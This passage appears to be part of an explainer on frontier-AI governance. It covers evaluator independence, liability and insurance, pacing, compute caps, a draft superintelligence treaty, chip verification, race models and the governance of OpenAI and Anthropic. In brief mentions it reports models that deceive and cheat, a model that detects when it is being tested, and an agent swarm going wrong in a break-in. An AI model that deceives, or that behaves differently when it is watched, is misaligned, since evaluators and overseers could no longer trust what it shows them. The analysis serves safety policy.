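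Giving evaluators access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what they publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though both had publicly promised evaluators independence the month before. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report on Calder's model might help someone make the virus. A fair compromise would let an independent body settle disputes about cuts, because neither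 the company nor the evaluator is neutral.

Paying evaluators creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic's conditions for independence require evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. But Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. A levy on developers, distributed by a public body, might remove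 the direct dependence, but it would need a law.

Team size is another limit. METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that Jacob Krell, who works for the security company Suzu Labs, said six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His company sells security services, but the objection is sound. A team of six can still find a serious fault if it chooses where to look, but it cannot honestly report that there are no others.

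A safety case requires Calder to persuade a regulator that its model is safe before release, whereas normally an auditor who doubts the model has to find a fault. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Calder might start its case by admitting that the model knows how to make the virus. It would then argue that users cannot get this knowledge past the filters, and that thieves cannot steal the model and remove the filters. Calder would support the first claim with the results of attempts by skilled outsiders to break the filters, and the second with a test of its security. The regulator could reject the whole case if either claim failed. Calder could, however, write a persuasive document for a conclusion it has already reached. Independent reviewers can look for missing arguments,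 but somebody still has to decide how much risk counts as "safe enough", and that decision is as much political as technical.

Meeting these duties costs money, which matters more to a start-up than to Google. The 10^26 threshold exempts most small firms, and a law could require the deepest audits only of the leading developers. But a small firm may train a dangerous model with less computing power, and then none of these duties would apply to it.

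### What liability changes

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to be careful even when nobody is inspecting it, but the strength of that reason depends on the legal rule. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that in practice, courts judging negligence compare a company with the best practice in its industry, which is a low standard if the whole industry takes too little care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was.

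Suppose strict liability applies and Calder's model, if released now, has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. Three more months of work on the filters would cost $50 million and reduce the chance to 1%. The work is worth $100 million to society (1% of $10 billion), twice what it costs. Whether Calder does it depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for.

| Calder's position | What the work saves Calder | Does Calder pay for it? |
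|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | No |
| Liability, with assets above $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Liability, with assets of $4 billion | $40 million | No |
| Assets of $4 billion and $2 billion of insurance, priced by risk | $60 million | Yes |
| Assets of $4 billion and $2 billion of insurance, at the same price either way | $40 million | No |

A company that cares only about money will take a precaution if the precaution costs less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Calder has $4 billion, so it would go bankrupt before paying $10 billion in damages, and the remaining $6 billion does not affect its decision. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

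Even rich companies are judgment-proof for larger disasters, meaning they could not pay the full damages. If a release threatened $1 trillion of damage, reducing the risk from 2% to 1% would be worth $10 billion to society. A developer with $80 billion of assets would save only $800 million in expected liability, so it would reject any precaution that cost more than that. After human extinction, no one would be left to sue.

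Liability also depends on proof of causation. If someone used several models and a university library to make a virus, a court might never establish that they needed Calder's model to do it.

### Can insurance fill the gap?

Compulsory insurance turns a possible future loss into a bill the company must pay now. In the table's fourth row, insurance priced at the expected loss costs Calder $40 million if it releases at once (2% of $2 billion) and $20 million if it does the extra work. Together with the $40 million Calder saves by protecting its own assets, the $20 million saved on insurance brings the benefit of the extra work to $60 million, which is more than the $50 million it costs.

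The extra incentive exists only if the insurer notices the work and charges less for it. A larger policy could even make Calder less careful than it would be without insurance, an effect economists call moral hazard. If the policy covered the full $10 billion at a fixed price, Calder would bear none of the loss.

Insurers can also counter it by inspecting a customer, or by refusing cover until the customer takes particular precautions. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power stations and bases its prices partly on what they find. Trout's evidence on pollution suggests that insurance has reduced harm from large accidents (oil spills and leaking storage tanks) but has sometimes increased harm from small, frequent pollution.

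Trout does not think judgment-proofness is the AI industry's main problem. He tested whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, while many start-ups probably could not. Trout thought Anthropic might be an exception, because it might have been able to raise the money from investors. It has since raised $81 billion from its share sale, so it could now pay. But a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. In the trillion-dollar example, the precaution was worth $10 billion, but the developer was willing to spend at most $800 million on it. Adding $20 billion of insurance priced by risk would raise that only to $1 billion. Insurance can therefore strengthen a company's incentive to prevent accidents that cost somewhat more than its assets, but it cannot do enough for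 the worst outcomes that advocates fear.

He puts more weight on the race for customers, overconfident founders and safety research that competitors can copy for free. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. A specialised insurer might help with these problems by funding research for the whole industry and requiring every company it insures to adopt the results.

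Using insurance to make developers check risks would need a carefully designed law. Trout expects little from a broad requirement to carry about $100 million of insurance, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries that have no reason to challenge them. He prefers to require a few leading developers to carry $2 billion or more. Their policies could not exclude catastrophes such as biological attacks or come from a company's own subsidiary.

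Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer that much. Trout therefore suggests encouraging AI companies to set up a jointly owned insurer, and threatening to make the insurance industry provide one if they don't. At 10% of the cover, the premium would be $200 million a year, which is about 0.25% of Anthropic's October run rate but twice the income of a start-up that earns $100 million. Trout suggests scaling the cover to a company's activity if the law includes smaller developers.

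Critics of insurance doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one, because there are few past losses to study and most of the experts work for the developers. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from releasing models too quickly or too widely. That is plausible, but such a premium gives Calder no reason to fix its filters. Insurers have also misjudged unfamiliar disasters before, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and business losses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund his research.

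### A fixed share for safety

A spending quota deals more directly with research that competitors can copy. In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so the quota would have required it to spend about $1.7 billion on safety and ethical use. If every leading developer had to meet the quota, none would fall behind the others by complying, although developers in countries without the rule would gain an advantage.

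The hardest part is deciding which work counts toward the quota. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell, so a company could meet much of the quota by relabelling work it already does. Only a specialist could judge whether Calder's research was useful, although an accountant could confirm the spending. The quota also would not stop Calder from releasing the model, though the research might have produced better filters before Calder needed them.

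## How would development be slowed, capped or stopped?

Audits, insurance and spending rules might make Calder more careful, but most versions would still let it train its model. Some advocates want to restrain development by making companies wait, limiting the size of training runs or prohibiting certain systems. These restraints need not affect the AI people already use. If governments stopped companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful, ChatGPT and Claude could carry on as before, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from a careers charity.

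The table applies the main measures to Calder's planned run, roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Measure | What it would mean for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Calder trains the model but waits before using it to build a successor | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait |
| Licensing | Calder needs permission before it starts | When the agency approves the run |
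| Compute cap of 10^24 | Calder may not do the run, which is 200 times too large | When the government raises the cap |
| Conditional pause | Calder may not start, whatever precautions it takes | When the stated conditions hold, such as a working regulator |
| Ban on superintelligence | Calder may train only a model that falls short of the legal definition | Never, or when scientists agree that it is safe |
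| Treaty | Calder cannot move the run abroad either | When the member governments agree |

### Slowing down without stopping

Pacing means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting it. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

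1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who could also check any promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

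Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development, and Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version is much weaker because a model that stays inside the company can still do harm there and help build its successor.

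Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit depends on companies using the time for that work, which is one reason he wants evaluators inside the companies before a slowdown begins.

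According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his November sequel also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, and letting a qualified agency extend the wait. If Calder needed each new model's help to build the next one, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, however fast its models worked. The rule would hardly affect a company that releases one major model a year, but it would greatly slow development if AI began to produce a new generation every few weeks.

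Four generations a year would still be very fast. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports an objection from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, that nothing in the proposal would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right if the agency never extends the wait. Amodei would presumably answer with his fifth principle, which would let regulators block a model that passes a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. But he leaves it to an agency to set those levels and suggests none himself, so nobody can yet say how much the principle would slow development.

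It also requires tests that regulators can trust. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do, so approving models one by one would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Some evidence supports this. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that safety researchers were testing it.

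### From licences to a ban

A licensing system would require Calder to get permission before it trained a large model. Amodei's proposal comes close to this, since regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. But the licensing agency would have to decide before training, when no one can confidently predict what the model will be able to do. It could judge only Calder itself, based on how well the company guards its models, what it plans to test and whether it has kept earlier promises.

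A compute cap prohibits every training run above a certain size, so it doesn't require prediction. Calder knows the size in advance, and an inspector can check it. But size is a poor guide to danger, which is why Amodei prefers limits on capability. However, a capability test usually comes after at least some training, when the model may already be worth stealing.

A conditional pause would stop all development above a stated level until a condition was met, and that condition is the most important part of any such proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had rules for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*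 (2026). A determined government could create such an agency in a year or two without anyone having learned to control a superintelligent system. The scientific agreement that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement requires might take decades.

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. The official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. A separate clause covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Casar describes the target as AI too powerful for humans to control, but the first definition also includes systems that people can control, and a prosecutor might apply it to models already on sale. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison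 for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. Developers facing such severe penalties would need a much more precise definition of what is banned.

### A draft treaty

A national ban does not bind developers in other countries, so MIRI has drafted a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

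The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which other countries could later join. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that managed the details. The draft divides training runs by size:

- Anyone may do a run of up to 10^22 operations without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
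- Runs above 10^24 are illegal. For further training of a model that already exists, the limit is 10^23.

Some existing models already exceed these limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24. The threshold in several current laws is 100 times the draft's upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows where the danger begins and models of a given size keep getting better. They point out that countries have agreed to limits below their existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The technical body could allow exceptions for safer uses, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

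The draft would enforce the limits by restricting who may hold chips. It allows no more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or the equivalent computing power outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running perfectly, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, two years to perform 10^24, and 400 years to complete Calder's run.

Members would also have to stop research that makes general AI models more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and a ban on imports of AI chips and the machines that make them. If these measures failed, members could "disrupt" those countries' AI projects. Barnett (2026) writes more explicitly in *The Closing Window* that extreme cases might require military force. A government that signed such a treaty would have to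 be prepared to attack another country's data centre, and other governments would have to believe that it would.

The restrictions would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest this might require, among other things, years of researchers successfully solving alignment problems. They accept that it could take decades.

PauseAI's American branch wants a treaty banning both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, whereas MIRI's draft treaty mentions only superintelligence. This makes little difference in practice, because the draft is meant to halt progress before anyone builds a general system that can automate AI research. PauseAI's demand is simple enough for a volunteer to explain to a member of Congress. MIRI's draft is more detailed, with specific numbers and procedures for negotiators to discuss. MIRI calls the numbers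 guesses and admits that no government is yet willing to sign, so it also suggests starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information.

### What inspectors could check

Frontier AI is easier to monitor than most software because it needs thousands of specialised chips. The following table combines the methods and weaknesses that Barnett and Scher and colleagues describe.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What might escape them |
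|---|---|---|
| How many new chips there are | Records from the few factories that make them | Chips made by some new process, though these usually take decades to mature |
| Who has the existing chips | Sales records, compulsory reports, whistleblowers | Smuggled chips, which leave no proper records |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite and heat images, electricity use | Chips inside military sites |
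| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, cameras, monitoring devices on the chips | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Whether small clusters are working together | Patterns in internet traffic, intelligence work | A skilled operator who disguises the traffic |
| What researchers are working on | Interviews, whistleblowers | Secret state programmes, or AI systems that do the research |

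Counting chips works best at large sites. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling, which a power company would notice. Sixteen need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes inspection easier.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to tell whether the chips are training models or running existing ones. Barnett writes that the devices for this must get beyond prototypes and withstand governments' attempts to defeat them. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access. If neither side trusted the monitoring at all, both could switch off their chips and let each other confirm it, but they would then lose the benefits of today's AI as well.

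Someone could also spread a forbidden run over many small, unmonitored clusters. Doing Calder's run this way in six months would take at least 800 clusters of 16 chips and cost about $400 million in 2025 prices. A run of 10^24 operations would take only four clusters and cost $2 million. Real clusters would be slower, especially over ordinary internet connections. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so both runs would be illegal, but that would not help anyone find them. The smaller run is only mildly worrying at present because it would use less computing power than DeepSeek-R1 did, but it would become a serious problem if algorithms improved.

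Arms control offers some encouragement for verifying limits on AI, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But deleting a model is harder to verify than destroying a missile, because inspectors can watch a missile being cut up but have no way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. The largest freely available models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may need only a few. Verification therefore has a much better chance if it begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

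### Export controls on chips

Chip export controls are the only tool for restraining AI development already in wide use, and advocates want them for two purposes. Amodei wants to slow China down so that American companies can take more care. According to The Indian Express, he supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against model theft. Barnett wants to keep chips and the means of making them in few enough places for inspectors to track.

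The two purposes sometimes conflict. Barnett suggests that small buyers should rent computing power in large data centres instead of owning chips, since this keeps the hardware where inspectors can find it. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants to limit China's remote access to data centres, which would give Chinese companies another reason to want their own. Controls also create a market for smugglers, and smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. The controls may still be worth having, because China would have less to hide if it had far fewer chips. But they do nothing to restrain the companies that hold most of the chips now.

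### Would China join?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that China would refuse to join and then overtake the United States. MIRI's own estimate of a six-month lead suggests this is a serious objection to an American pause, though less so to a short delay. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz himself thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.

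The objection has much less force against a treaty that would bind both countries, because neither would have to stop unless the other did. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. That is a fair request, because if he would still oppose the pause, China is not his main reason.

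Neither government looks ready to sign, though. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back and shut it out of AI governance. It had some reason to, since he proposed both cooperation and tighter export controls in the same essay. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

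Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, because an uncontrollable superintelligent system would threaten China and the United States equally. That is plausible for leaders who believe the risk is high, but a leader who thinks it is 1% might prefer to take the chance and try to win, especially if he suspects the other side of cheating.

### Would a cap hold?

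Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as Calder's in a little under five years. Barnett cites estimates as high as a 60-fold fall each year, which would shorten the time to about 16 months.

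Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The other option is to restrict research, as MIRI's draft does. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for officials to interview. Such restrictions would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves. A cap might also slow the improvement in algorithms, since researchers test many ideas through large experiments, but nobody has tried one. On the available estimates, a cap alone would delay development by one to five years. Restrictions on research could extend that delay, but they would also curtail scientific freedom.

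A pause could also end in a sudden jump in development. If factories kept producing chips and the world's stock doubled every year, a three-year pause would end with eight times as much computing power as it began with, and developers could use it all at once. MIRI's draft treaty would put new chips into monitored data centres and could raise the cap gradually. But Scher and colleagues concede that chips would still accumulate, because the draft lets people keep using existing models, and that a country that left the treaty could use its share at once. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they judged that such a treaty would be even less likely to be adopted. The problem is worst for a short pause with a fixed end date, because everyone would know when to have their chips ready. Barnett adds that countries might stockpile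 chips in advance if they expected a ban.

### Who would hold the power?

To enforce a treaty like MIRI's, governments would have to track chips, watch training runs and keep lists of researchers. An authoritarian government could misuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligent system and kept control of it would leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest keeping the powers narrow, adding international checks and being open about how officials use these powers.

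Their comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because they believe that developers are not on course to control superintelligence. If they are right, those one to ten people would not be in charge of anything. The treaty, by contrast, would concentrate power from the day it came into force. The United States and China could veto each other's exceptions to the training limits, but no other country could block an exception they both wanted. A wider council would reduce this danger but make every decision slower.

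### Does delay make restraint harder?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Chips spread to more owners, algorithms improve, and companies learn to train models across separate sites. Economies come to depend on AI, and the companies that sell it gain influence. A government that refuses to admit inspectors can reverse that decision, but it is almost impossible to undo the spread of better algorithms or of a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded.

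Barnett thinks no one will recognise the point of no return until after it has passed, so governments should act early. Taken alone, that argument would justify a halt at almost any time, including in 2023, when Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little. Barnett avoids this problem by recommending that governments prepare for a halt rather than impose one immediately. He wants them to find existing chips, build location trackers into new ones, fund research on monitoring, require developers to report dangerous capabilities and start talks with China. MIRI, where Barnett works, wants the halt itself, but people with milder views also support preparing for one. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, favour "low-regret" steps that would do little harm if the risk turned out to be exaggerated.

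Delay may also make restraint politically easier. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have made politicians and company heads more willing to discuss a slowdown than they were in 2023. A government that waits could therefore have more public support for strict measures but fewer ways to enforce them. Preparing now would help with enforcement, but opponents of a halt have a reason to resist even that because, by Barnett's account, slowing AI takes largely the same monitoring system as stopping it.

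## How do investment incentives work against safeguards?

When a developer delays a model for safety work, it bears the cost of the delay, but most of the benefit goes to people who own none of its shares. This alone is reason to expect too few safeguards, even if nobody at the company is reckless. Competition makes the problem worse, as do investors, who can press companies directly, and lobbyists, who can influence the law.

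### Who bears the cost?

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, as when a factory's smoke makes its neighbours ill. Catastrophic AI risk is an extreme case, because an AI company's owners can't lose more than their shares are worth, however many other people die.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what prevention is worth to everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the figure of about $10 million that US government agencies use to value an average life when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger were 10 to 20 years away and spending could remove it entirely, people could reasonably spend 5–10% of their income on it every year. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when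 Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough size for the externality. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion, with 5,000 staff, is considering a release that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The owners' expected loss is $10 billion, and the risk to the staff's lives, valued in the same way, adds $500 million. A company that counted only those losses would take the risk for any gain above $10.5 billion, which is less than a three-thousandth of what avoiding the risk is worth to Americans alone. Few executives would reason this coldly, since they have families and consciences, but the gap is so wide that even a company that cared a good deal about outsiders could take far too much risk.

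Money cannot remove the whole danger, so Jones also models how well the spending works. These are his assumptions.

| Assumption | Main case | Range in his simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything on prevention | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
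| Value of an average remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Weight given to future generations | None | None |

In the main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs. In 33% of them, the best policy was to spend nothing.

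Those zeros follow from a simple calculation. In the main case, eliminating the removable part of the risk is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. Multiplying this by ten years and by the 50% effectiveness of spending gives 3. Some spending is worthwhile whenever the result is above 1. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the money would be better spent elsewhere. The same would be true if spending were a fifth as effective.

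The four hyperscalers plan to spend roughly $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about 2.5 per cent of American GDP. The rough guess for what donors spend on AI safety was $800 million. That excludes the companies' own safety research, but spending on it would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Jones's weakest assumption is how effective the spending would be, which he chose rather than measured. A small field could not usefully absorb $290 billion next year, because too few people know how to do the work. Jones says in an article by Gilson (2026) that he cannot give the exact figure. His broader conclusion that spending should be much higher is better supported. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue from ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of people in the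 distant future.

### Why would developers race?

Competition can make developers take risks that none of them would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen in a simple mathematical model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each decides how careful to be.

- Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
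- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

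If two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no danger. If one team then reduces its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, a gain of 0.01. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other team does the same for the same reason.

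As safety falls, winning becomes less attractive, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. When both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, a team that cut safety by another 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so both stop cutting. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, as it had at the start, but there is now a 50% chance of disaster.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and some variations.

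| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity halved (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill matters more (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, because a team is more willing to risk disaster to stop a rival it dislikes. More teams usually increase it too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

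Information about capabilities can lead teams to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, leaving an 80% chance of disaster.

This is mostly not an argument against the disclosure laws that many advocates want. In the model, the dangerous information is how capable rivals are, and AI companies already advertise that with every release. Audits and embedded evaluators would also reveal how careful rivals are, which could help competitors trust each other enough to agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out of the race but do not model them.

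The model leaves out much else. Its race has one finish and one winner, whereas real companies release many models and overtake each other repeatedly. It has no governments, courts or paying customers, and it omits the public, who would suffer in a disaster but have no influence on how careful the teams are. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader suggested adding a regulator, and someone raised the possibility that a team might need some safety to build an AI that works at all. Because of these omissions, the model's percentages are not forecasts. The model does show that competitors can end up in serious danger without stupidity or malice, and that no team can escape by becoming careful alone, since it would probably lose to a less careful one.

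"Pacing the Frontier" describes much the same trap. Barnett adds that the temptation may be greatest for models that can automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of models that can do harm directly.

### Who controls the companies?

A company could in principle resist these pressures if its directors did not answer to investors. OpenAI's founders tried to arrange this by setting it up as a non-profit in 2015. When it needed far more money in 2019, they created a subsidiary that capped investors' profits, with the first investors limited to 100 times what they put in. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

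On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

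The common account of Altman's dismissal, in which investors beat a safety-minded board, is only partly right. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, and that the old board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever its reason, the board had the legal power to remove him but could not make its decision last. Investors did not need votes to get it reversed, because the staff were ready to move to a company that already had the computing power.

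Investors also used new funding to press OpenAI to change its structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not do so within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could halve a planned $40 billion funding round if the change was not complete by the end of 2025. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after former employees and others objected and it held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

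The conversion went ahead in October 2025, removing the limits on profits and making OpenAI a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general obtained two important conditions: directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

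On paper, these safety powers are stronger than those of most companies' directors. But nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board at the time of the conversion, so the company's own directors were largely responsible for checking it. The committee could also face the same difficulty the board faced in 2023 if it blocked a model that the value of the staff's shares depended on.

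Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, gave the power to choose a majority of its directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects shareholders if the trust acts foolishly, but it also makes the trust a weak check on shareholders who are united against it.

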